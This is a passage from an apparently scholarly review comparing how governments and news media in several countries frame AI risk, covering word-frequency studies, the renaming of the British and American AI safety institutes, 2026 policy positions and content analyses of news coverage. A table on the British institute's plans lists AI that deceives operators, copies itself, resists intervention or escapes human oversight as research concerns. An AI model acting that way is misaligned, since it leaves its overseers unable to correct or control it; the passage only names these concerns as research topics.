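By the other counts, American officials used the vocabulary of the regulatory frame about as much as European officials did, which also fits poorly with the idea of a government that leaves AI to the market. "Right" connects to 18 terms on the American map and 15 on the European one, and "privacy" connects to 17 on the American map. Many of the American texts date from Biden's presidency, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

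In the Chinese texts, *anquan* appeared in about 37 percent of all windows, compared with 22 percent for "safety" in the EU texts and 14 percent in the American ones. This comparison makes Chinese officials seem far more preoccupied with safety, partly because *anquan* also means "security". Counting windows that contain either English word raises the shares to about 27 percent for the EU and 25 percent for the United States. That removes nearly half of the gap between China and the United States, though China still has the highest share.

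Guo and Zhang also argue that *anquan* is in practice "synonymous with the maintenance of social order", because its closest neighbour is *wending*, or stability. However, *wending* appeared in only 6 percent of the windows that contained *anquan*. *Wending* can also describe a service that runs without interruption, as in Article 13 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which requires companies to provide a safe, stable and continuous service. A word count cannot distinguish this meaning from social stability. All 75 windows that contained the phrase for "rights and interests" also contained *anquan*. None of the 49 leading terms in the published Chinese table means "risk", although the table includes words for attack and prevention.

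Guo and Zhang have stronger evidence for differences in procedure. European texts discuss certification at length, and Chinese texts discuss labels on AI-generated content. These differences alone do not make cooperation impossible. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) searched more than 40 policy and company documents from the United States and China for overlap and identified potential common ground for talks. A search for shared topics will find more agreement than a search for distinctive vocabulary, so neither result shows how far apart the governments are. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts describe an ideal of governance and that officials may enforce it differently.

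### Threats and risks in 25 American texts

American institutions disagree in ways that a single map of American policy doesn't show. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often the codes appeared alone and together. They used the results to distinguish language about threats from language about risks.

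Two official documents show the difference. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in its 2019 interim report. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codes the researchers assigned to that report, and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In Biden's 2023 order, "militarization" made up 1.60 percent and "regulation" 20.32 percent. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement on AI and development, contained no security language of either kind.

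Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the president's politics, as well as an institution's job, might affect how it describes AI, since most of the threat talk came from Trump's first term and more of the risk talk from Biden's. They left this open because Trump's 2020 order on AI in federal agencies also read more like risk talk. Their main comparison cannot separate the two explanations because the commission and the White House wrote under different presidents. A better test would compare a defence body with a civilian agency in the same year.

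Technical experts often described AI as a threat to humanity as a whole, a framing that securitization researchers call macrosecuritization. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, presented the United States as the defender of the "free world" against rivals such as China.

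A government that acts out of concern for its own country can still protect others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of an American rule that would require AI companies to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against Chinese theft. The rule would also make the weights harder for criminals to get. A race to build the most powerful AI first would have the opposite effect, because it would give every government a reason to be less careful.

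The percentages do not measure how common security talk is in Washington. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so they were bound to find a lot of such talk. Their study is better evidence that two parts of one government can frame AI differently, which weakens any explanation based on a single national culture.

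### A race to write the rules

Mokry and Gurol found the competition frame, which is supposed to be typically American, in China, the United States and the EU. Their frame analysis, *Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence* (2024), examined how each power imagines global AI rules and its own part in making them. All three wanted to lead a new race over AI regulation, which produced a flurry of proposals. Practical ideas for coordinating these proposals were secondary. Only recently had the three begun to explain why global rules were necessary.

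It is hard to divide countries into those that compete and those that regulate, because the same policy may serve both aims. An EU official who calls for strict worldwide standards may be trying to protect people's rights and also to keep Europe influential, but the proposal will usually mention only the first aim. Richter and colleagues' German interviewees combined the two openly, describing well-regulated innovation as a way for Europe to stay relevant.

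### Security inside European regulation

Governments increasingly use regulation to keep their countries secure, for example by making companies protect their computer systems. In *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation*, Daniel Mügge, a political economist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that "there also is more security in regulation", meaning that security concerns increasingly shape regulation. Officials who once judged a technology by its effects on trade, consumers or privacy start to consider how an enemy could use it.

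The European Commission deliberately left military AI out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Mügge thought that security reasoning still influenced EU AI policy in two ways. In the dispute over facial recognition, the Commission proposed exceptions for the police. In foreign policy, advocates of an alliance against China wanted the EU to align its rules with American ones and give up its ambition for a separate European approach.

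Mügge expected this to have mixed effects on the EU's power. The Commission has little authority over defence but a great deal over trade and product rules, so it gains influence over member states when product rules become a security matter. But if security considerations decide who may sell technology in Europe, the Commission can no longer offer other countries market access in exchange for concessions on other subjects.

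He wrote while the law was still being negotiated and called the outcome undecided. The version the EU adopted in 2024 supports part of his argument. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security. Both provisions narrow the regulatory frame but do not replace it, since most of the Act still deals with products and rights.

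Security reasoning has gone further in European industrial policy. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) examined four measures, including the EU Chips Act and the Critical Raw Materials Act, and found that the Commission won over business opponents by presenting intervention as protection for the single market. Formal legal change lagged behind this language because money was short and member states disagreed. The measures concern subsidies and supplies more than AI risk, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act.

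### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The new names suggest that Britain began to frame AI more in terms of security and the United States more in terms of competition, though the institutes' work may not have changed.

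The British institute never dealt only with accidents. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that both safety and security were "in scope" and that the institute was not a regulator. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", yet Kyle also said that its work "won't change". The institute's plans before and after compare as follows:

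| | Plan of November 2023 | Research agenda after the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biological and chemical science, weapons, disinformation | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse |
| Loss of control | AI that deceives operators, copies itself or resists intervention | Autonomous systems that escape human oversight |
| Effects on society | Manipulation, privacy, bias, discrimination, trust in institutions | Societal resilience, human influence |

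The later entries come from the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. The clearest change is the loss of bias and discrimination, both of which the 2023 plan had listed. The promise to drop freedom of speech changed little because it was not among that plan's four priorities. The institute kept its work on loss of control, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on the subject and another on societal impacts. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute offered to fund research on preventing harm from misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

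The UK government had also done some of this narrowing before it renamed the institute. In *AI Safety Summit*, an introduction to its 2023 international meeting, it chose misuse and loss of control as the main topics and left bias, discrimination and misinformation to existing international bodies. But in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, technology experts worried that the government was "pivoting away" from safety towards national security. The institute's own account supports their criticism on bias but contradicts it on research into AI systems that might escape control.

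Spending and staff time on each topic would be a better test of priorities. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but these totals do not show how much goes to each topic. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which suggests close links with the security services. But its listed research areas also include alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended) and societal resilience.

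The American announcement broke more sharply with earlier language. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI would remain part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and continue to test AI through voluntary agreements with companies. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

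Lutnick's department also gave CAISI tasks that fit its new name better. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of "adversaries", look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, follow the state of international competition, and protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The announcement did not mention bias or loss of control, but it was a short press statement and may have left out continuing work.

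Outside observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described it as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's "core mission" continued under another name. Both accounts are partly right, because the institute, a technical testing body, continued to test dangerous capabilities but also took on the job of arguing against other countries' laws.

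Both renamings followed a change of government. Conservative ministers founded the British institute and a Labour minister renamed it, while the American one was founded under Biden and renamed under Trump. Neither country's culture or legal tradition can have changed much in less than two years, so the timing fits explanations based on political actors and economic interests better than those based on lasting national values.

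### Official positions in December 2026

The EU still has the most comprehensive AI law of the three powers, but it has postponed an important part of it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). "High risk" was also the best-connected term on Guo and Zhang's European map, so the regulatory language that stands out most in their word analysis refers to duties that companies do not yet have to meet.

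The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). So the EU delayed general duties while it acted quickly against a specific, easily recognised abuse.

The American government relies on voluntary commitments from companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September 2026. To put it into practice, they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Members of Congress have proposed a federal regulator with power to block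 dangerous models, but none of their three main proposals had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

An audit requested by the White House goes beyond a pure market approach, even if no law requires it. It is also closer to the regulatory frame than Lutnick's language in 2025 was. However, the government could not penalize a company for breaking its promise with anything comparable to a fine under the AI Act.

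The accord makes official attention to AI harder to measure in American documents. Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A researcher who searches only for "artificial intelligence" could record a fall in attention when only the vocabulary has changed.

China's rules combine political control with protections familiar to many Europeans. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures* requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the state. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, sex and age, and to respect privacy and intellectual property. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and register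 their algorithms. Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated content, which explains why "labelling" ranks so high on Guo and Zhang's Chinese map.

Chinese officials also write about technical dangers. In September 2025, a national standards committee published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which divides risks into those in the technology itself, those from its use and the resulting risks to society. It covers the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control, both of which British officials also give priority. The framework is guidance, whereas the *Interim Measures* are binding.

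Britain does not fit neatly into any of the three models. A large state body tests the most advanced AI models, often before their release, but cannot forbid a company to release one. This is the closest official example of the technical-security frame. It also resembles the arrangement Jasanoff's work on biotechnology would lead us to expect, with trusted experts at the centre, except that Britain's embryo authority had legal powers.

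### How well three models describe the world

In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok (2025) defended the usual view that the United States, China and Europe still lead digital governance and influence other countries' choices. The documents from late 2026 partly support this view. Europe has a general AI law, US federal policy relies mostly on voluntary commitments, and Chinese companies must register public-facing services with the state.

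LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures*, which analysed the texts of national AI strategies, points out that the labels "innovation-led", "regulation-led" and "state-led" do not describe the same kind of thing. Innovation is a goal, regulation is a tool and the state is an actor. A government can use regulation to promote innovation under close state direction, and China's does something like this. The analysis also found that governments combine their priorities in more ways than three models can show.

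CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) places governments on two separate scales. One measures the state's direct control of AI, and the other measures how much power private companies have and how widely it is spread. China combines strong state control with companies that are effectively subordinate to the state. A government can also move along one scale without moving along the other. For example, the Digital Omnibus temporarily loosened the EU's direct control without making the AI industry more or less concentrated.

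The Bennett School's *Plural Pragmatism* (2026) analysed 327 official documents published between 2015 and 2024 by the African Union, the G20 and two groups of Asian and Pacific countries. It concluded that reducing international AI policy to an American-Chinese race and European regulation misrepresents it. Joint documents need the agreement of many governments, which probably makes them milder than national ones. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that every other country follows the United States, China or the European Union.

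The archives researchers use can reinforce the focus on a few powerful countries. MIT's *AI Governance Map* draws on about 1,000 documents from AGORA, a collection of mostly American texts in English, the majority of them federal. A count across the whole collection would therefore largely measure what the US federal government writes about. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted the same collection for their comparison with China.

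### Official texts and their audiences

Governments write official documents with particular readers in mind. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, asks whether official calls for cooperation are sincere or only cover a widening technological divide. Readers cannot tell from a strategy's wording, because a government that only wants to look cooperative might use the same words as one that wants to cooperate. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, warn against reading American, Chinese and EU documents only as statements of material interest, since governments also use their visions of AI to give themselves and their citizens a sense of security.

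When discussing its renamed institute, the British government described AI risk differently to different audiences. The press release for the Munich conference, where many of the listeners worked in defence, stressed hostile users of AI. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department, Kyle (2025) added that danger might also come "from the models themselves". A researcher who coded only the letter would therefore have given more weight to loss of control than one who coded only the press release, which omitted it.

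Kyle also told Onwurah that the new name brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he cited no survey. British voters may well have wanted a body that focused on crime and national security, or they may have cared more about biased decisions on loans and jobs. His letter is good evidence of what a minister wanted Parliament to think about public opinion, but only data from the public could show whether he was right.

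## How news media in different countries cover AI risk

Far more people read the news than read government strategies on AI, so news coverage is better evidence of what a country's public hears about AI risk. Yet only 3.2 percent of the 251 studies of public attitudes that Biały and colleagues reviewed analysed news media. Researchers who compare coverage across countries mostly use content analysis, sorting many texts into defined categories and counting the texts in each. They look at which harms journalists write about and how cautious or hopeful the articles are.

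### Six countries and 36,793 harms

The most detailed comparison of harms by country comes from Allaham and colleagues. They collected English-language online articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and processed them in four steps:

1. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 40 terms such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "predictive policing", and kept only sites on a list of established news sources. This gave 178,172 links, from which they managed to download 31,252 articles. The other pages had disappeared or required a subscription or an account.
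2. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, judged whether each article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad. It found one in 20,935 articles.
3. The model then summarised each harm in a single sentence. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles.
4. Finally, the model put each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk.

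Allaham and colleagues were satisfied with the model's summaries of 48 articles in a sample of 50. When the model sorted 300 harms that they had also sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

The table gives the percentage of each country's harm articles that mention each of the five most common types of harm. An article can mention more than one type.

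| | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| System safety and failures | 20.0 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
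| Number of harm articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and weapons, took up a smaller share of coverage in the United States than in any of the other five countries. This suggests that American journalists don't see AI mainly as a security matter. The American share for system safety was fairly high, but Britain's was only about one percentage point lower.

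However, these categories do not match the four frames. Malicious use also covers fraud, fake sexual images and students who cheat with chatbots, so Australia's high figure does not necessarily mean that Australians read a lot about hostile states. The socioeconomic category is even broader. It includes job losses, the energy use of data centres, weak regulation ("governance failure") and the dangers of an AI race. An article that calls for a new law and one that warns about competition with China could therefore both count as socioeconomic.

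Some of the national samples are also very small. Israel has the highest share of articles on system safety, but that share is only 57 of 266 articles. Even if the 266 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 16 to 26 percent, a range that includes the American, British and South African figures. The gap between Australia and the United States on malicious use is too large to be explained by this kind of sampling error.

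A single newspaper can also dominate a country's results. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71 percent of the Israeli harm articles, and the Daily Maverick supplied 72 percent of the South African ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's high socioeconomic share may reflect the importance of social justice there, though they do not claim expertise on the country. The share could also reflect the interests of the Daily Maverick's editors.

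### Left and right in the United States

For the American articles, Allaham and colleagues also looked up each outlet's political leaning on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. Right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1 percent of their harm articles, compared with 36.2 percent for left-leaning outlets. They also mentioned discrimination or toxic content more often (36.1 versus 24.9 percent), but socioeconomic harm less often (25.7 versus 36.7 percent).

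On discrimination, the 11-point gap between left- and right-leaning outlets in America is slightly larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six countries. The outlets differed even more in their articles, where they disagreed about who the victims were and who was to blame. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots favoured the left. Left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

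When covering the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets stressed unreliable systems with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about loss of control and human extinction.

This division is evidence against a single American way of framing AI. It fits better with the idea that people's worldviews, or simply their party loyalties, shape which dangers they notice. But outlets in the right-leaning group published only about 6 percent of the American articles, and many of those came from conservative commentary sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters. Outlets rated "right-center", including Forbes and Fortune, mentioned socioeconomic harm more often than any other group, in 40.2 percent of their articles. The groups may therefore differ for reasons other than politics, such as whether they include business magazines or partisan blogs.

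### Rights harms and existential risks in 27 countries

An earlier study by the same team, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered more countries and used a different list of harms. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 of the 42,853 articles it examined from 27 countries. In every region, "societal" risks such as job losses and political manipulation were the most common, followed by "legal and rights-related" risks such as privacy violations and bias. Existential risks, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, appeared in about 7 percent of articles worldwide.

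In North America, 32.9 percent of harm articles mentioned legal and rights-related risks, which people often want the law to prevent, and 6.7 percent mentioned existential risks, the most extreme failure of AI safety. The ratio is about 4.9 to 1. Allaham and colleagues give both percentages only for North America, Europe and the whole sample. For the other regions, we can use their ranking of the regions to set limits on the ratio.

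| | Legal and rights (%) | Existential (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32.9 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Europe | 34.3 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Africa | 34.6 | below 6.7 | above 5.2 |
| Oceania | 38.3 | below 9.0 | above 4.3 |
| Asia | 29.5 | below 9.0 | above 3.3 |
| Middle East | 29.5 to 38.3 | about 9.0 | 3.3 to 4.3 |
| All 27 countries | 32.9 | 7.2 | 4.5 |

Europe had a slightly higher share of rights stories than North America but a larger lead in stories about existential risk, so its ratio of rights stories to existential risk stories is lower. This doesn't necessarily contradict the usual picture, in which Europeans care most about rights and rules.

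The ratio is not enough to settle the question, because a story about a rights harm is not necessarily about regulation. An article about a criminal who clones a woman's voice from her social media posts reports a violation of privacy but may never mention a law, and an article about the AI Act may not mention harm to anyone's rights. The legal category also includes cybercrime, so a report on an AI-assisted attack on a hospital could count as "legal and rights-related" even if it used the technical-security frame throughout.

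Allaham and colleagues created a category for AI governance, which would have come closer to regulation. It covered only harms that result from governance policies, so it would not have captured every story about a new law. They left the category out of the regional comparison because GPT-4o performed poorly on it. The model found only 54 percent of the cases that human coders had identified, and fewer than half of the harms it put in the category belonged there. They dropped five other categories for the same reason, including those for system failures and false information.

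The figures for existential risk should also be treated with some caution. The printed instructions described existential threats in terms of unequal access to AI, apparently because text was copied from another category by mistake. GPT-4o still correctly labelled 95 percent of the existential harms in the test sample, presumably because the category's name was clear enough, but about a quarter of the harms it labelled existential were something else.

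The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, supplied 68 percent of the European articles that the team downloaded, while Germany and France together supplied less than 7 percent. A ratio based on this sample is therefore poor evidence about countries subject to the AI Act.

### How much AI news is about harm at all

The two studies are not independent. Both used the same database, the same dates and almost identical search terms. The larger study's article counts for the six countries add up to 31,252, exactly the number in the smaller study, so the smaller sample almost certainly makes up 73 percent of the larger one. Any agreement between their results is therefore mostly due to counting the same articles.

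Because the two studies overlap, we can estimate what share of each country's AI coverage mentioned any harm, which Allaham and colleagues did not report by country. To do this, we divide the country's harm articles in the six-country study by its downloaded articles in the 27-country study.

| | AI articles downloaded | Articles with a harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1,193 | 561 | 47% |
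| United Kingdom | 4,846 | 2,114 | 44% |
| United States | 18,399 | 7,983 | 43% |
| South Africa | 484 | 206 | 43% |
| India | 4,957 | 1,255 | 25% |
| Israel | 1,373 | 266 | 19% |

Outlets in four of the countries mentioned harm at similar rates, while Indian and Israeli outlets mentioned it much less often. These differences are larger than most of the differences in the kinds of harm mentioned. They also change the ranking for system safety. Israel had the highest share of harm articles that mentioned system safety, but such articles made up about 4 percent of all its downloaded AI articles, compared with nearly 9 percent in the United States.

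Israel's figure may be low partly because the search terms included "weapons system", which probably picked up many Israeli articles about conventional arms. This explanation is less convincing for India, where journalists may really have written more about AI's benefits, or may write less negatively in general.

### North American caution and the tone of other news

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) addresses the press-habit explanation. Piper and Pearman collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 comparison articles, 1,000 from each region. The comparison articles came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", but AI was not one of their central topics. Some were false matches, such as stories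 about Air India.

Piper and Pearman asked two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. For example, if the moral of a story about biased hiring software was that companies should check their tools, the keyword might be "responsibility". They counted a moral as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words such as "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "fairness". The list mixes safety and security with fairness and accountability, so the score measures caution in general and does not separate the technical-security frame from the regulatory one.

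Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from the other regions. North American stories were more likely to teach scepticism or warn of greed and exploitation, and less likely to be about development, competitiveness or cooperation. [Ittefaq and colleagues had already found relatively negative coverage in North America in a 2025 comparison of 12 countries, as Piper and Pearman note, though they consider the word lists and topic models common in earlier research less reliable.]

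With the comparison articles, we can run the test of press habits described earlier by subtracting the tone of other news from the tone of AI news. Piper and Pearman estimated how likely an article in each region was to be negative. They published exact figures for North America and a range for the other regions, but we can work out approximate values for each region from their regression results.

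| | Negative AI articles | Negative comparison articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 41% | −8 points |
| Middle East | 15% | 22% | −7 points |
| China | 13% | 24% | −12 points |
| India | 14% | 15% | −1 point |

North American outlets were far more negative than the others in both columns, but they were less negative about AI than about other subjects, by roughly the same margin as the Middle Eastern outlets. By this test, their negative tone about AI mostly reflects their negative tone in general. Compared with their other articles, Chinese outlets covered AI the most favourably and Indian outlets the least.

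Piper and Pearman also recalculated the gap in cautionary morals while holding sentiment constant, in effect comparing negative North American articles with negative articles elsewhere, and likewise for neutral and positive ones. The gap fell from 15.1 to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they removed one newspaper at a time, so no single newspaper caused it. The remaining gap was mostly with China and India, and there was no clear difference between North America and the Middle East.

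But the adjustment may remove too much. An article that warns about AI is negative almost by definition, so comparing only articles of equal sentiment can hide the concern that researchers want to measure. Suppose two countries each publish 100 articles about AI, of which 60 are negative in country A and 30 in country B. In both countries, 90 percent of negative articles and 20 percent of the others have a cautionary moral. Country A then has 62 cautionary articles and country B has 41, but the gap of 21 disappears once sentiment is held constant. It would disappear whether journalists in country A were gloomy about everything or worried only about AI.

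The objection is stronger because Piper and Pearman asked the models whether the story represented *AI* positively, negatively or neutrally, not whether the story as a whole was negative. Their adjustment therefore removes much of any real difference in how journalists judge AI. The wording is also a problem for the comparison articles, many of which hardly discuss AI. The comparison with other news is sound if the models rated the general tone of those articles, but it gives little information about press habits if they rated the portrayal of AI.

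Probably between 5 and 15 points of North America's extra caution therefore concern AI itself. The large gap in the comparison articles makes the lower end more likely, provided that the models' ratings of those articles are sound. Piper and Pearman write in their abstract that a general negativity bias has "largely explained" the pattern. That claim is too strong because, as they acknowledge in their limitations section, their data cannot establish the cause.

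The sources journalists quote could affect the tone of their AI coverage. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found that their AI coverage was generally cautious but was more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, which analysed 3,560 articles from 13 online outlets, found that coverage focused heavily on product launches and workplace uses and that industry sources dominated. If journalists in one country depend more on company spokespeople, their articles will probably be more optimistic even if they hold the same views about AI as journalists elsewhere.

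### The race in the news

Competition is a prominent frame in American news about AI, but journalists use it less often than its reputation suggests. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, searched articles from 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and looked for four frames in them:

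| Frame | What it says about AI | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Countries or companies are in a race | 1,702 |
| World without work | Machines will replace human workers | 688 |
| Economic gold rush | AI will create enormous wealth | 670 |
| Killer robots | Weapons will choose targets without human supervision | 480 |

The competition frame was the most common, but only 2.6 percent of the AI articles used any of the four frames. Many of the others were financial reports or company news. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search counted the competition frame only when a phrase such as "arms race" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It would have missed an article that described Chinese progress as a threat without using such a phrase.

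About 30 percent of the competition talk (509 of 1,702 occurrences) came from the press release distributors PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, not from journalists. The frame also covered rivalry between businesses, and articles using it mentioned Google more than any other organisation. Much of what the search counted as a "race" may therefore have been ordinary marketing and business news rather than talk about rival states.

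The frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015 and later levelled out, though its total use grew along with the coverage. The study had only American sources, so it cannot show that the frame is more common in the United States than elsewhere. CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study of about 4,000 articles, looked at who used the frame to spur others into action. In the United States they came mainly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, and abroad most often from the French and Russian governments.

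Freie Universität Berlin's *Weapon, wonder or both?* (2026) summarises a study by Bárbara María Farías Mota of 6,829 articles from 12 major newspapers, half in the richer "global North" and half in the "global South". Rivalry between China and the United States was one of the main themes, and journalists often described it as a technological race or a matter of national security. This agrees with evidence from official documents that more than one country frames AI as a competition.

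Farías Mota also found two moments when AI became a more political subject. In 2018, the Cambridge Analytica scandal drew attention to the use of algorithms to influence elections. After ChatGPT launched in 2022, coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in two years, much of it about disinformation, elections and regulation. Events and products noticed in many countries at once can therefore change AI's prominence faster than any national tradition can.

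Newspapers in the South still put more hope in AI than those in the North, especially as a way to develop faster and depend less on foreign technology. This fits the explanation based on economic position, but it would also fit a general difference in tone between the two groups.

### Whether stories about risk slow adoption

A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that how a society talks about AI affects how quickly it adopts the technology. In this account, Western governments present AI as a danger to people's rights, which gives them a "negative mandate" to restrict it. They leave the details to several regulators with competing priorities, and hospitals and schools wait for guidance while staff quietly use AI tools. Chinese leaders present AI as a national mission, so institutions know that the state wants them to use it. The commentary draws on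 official documents and conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals.

The news studies partly support the claim that Western and Chinese stories differ. North American outlets published more cautionary AI stories than Chinese outlets did, and a gap remained after Piper and Pearman's adjustment. However, these studies did not measure adoption. *Weapon, wonder or both?* reports that adoption is roughly twice as high in the North as in the South, even though Farías Mota found more hope in southern newspapers. This makes it unlikely that the tone of coverage is the main reason some countries adopt AI faster than others, but it does not prove that cautious coverage is harmless, because wealth and infrastructure also affect adoption.

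The choice of documents also exaggerates the contrast. The commentary compares the EU's AI Act and an American statement on citizens' rights with China's national plan for developing AI. A plan to build an industry will nearly always be more optimistic than a law about product safety. China also has restrictive rules, and European governments have plans to promote AI.

The commentary is more persuasive about overlapping regulators. A hospital that receives conflicting instructions about patient data may well postpone buying an AI system, regardless of news coverage. To separate the effect of conflicting rules from that of storytelling, researchers would need to compare similar hospitals under similar rules in places where coverage differs. They would also need data over time to show that coverage changes opinion or policy.

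### What English-language archives leave out

Both studies by Allaham's team and the one by Piper and Pearman used only articles in English. This matters little for Australia but a great deal for China. Piper and Pearman represented China with the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, and China Daily, a state newspaper written largely for foreigners. Neither is a good guide to what most Chinese people read. Likewise, the German articles in the 27-country study came from outlets that publish in English, not from the main German newspapers.

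An English-only sample may also make countries look too similar, since newspapers in Hindi, Arabic or German might differ more. Allaham and colleagues found much the same ranking of risks in every region. They suggested that English-language media may have grown alike because journalists share ideas about what is newsworthy and technology companies influence coverage everywhere. They also pointed to the legacy of the British Empire in many of the countries.

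Research on coverage in other languages supports part of the regional pattern. The GDELT Project's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* analyzes 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage was more positive in South and East Asia, while Western media showed more "regulatory skepticism", so the difference in tone between North America and Asia is not just a result of choosing English-language newspapers. But Arabic sources were less optimistic than those in Hindi, Urdu or Spanish, so English-language outlets such as Gulf News and Al Jazeera English may not be representative of the Arab press.

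Neither of the Allaham team's studies covers Latin America. The research on Brazil found little discussion of wider social concerns, but the choice of newspaper may matter there too, because a leading newspaper can give quite a different impression of a country than a broad set of online outlets. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, reports that a comparison of the New York Times, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* found more critical coverage than earlier accounts of media hype had suggested.

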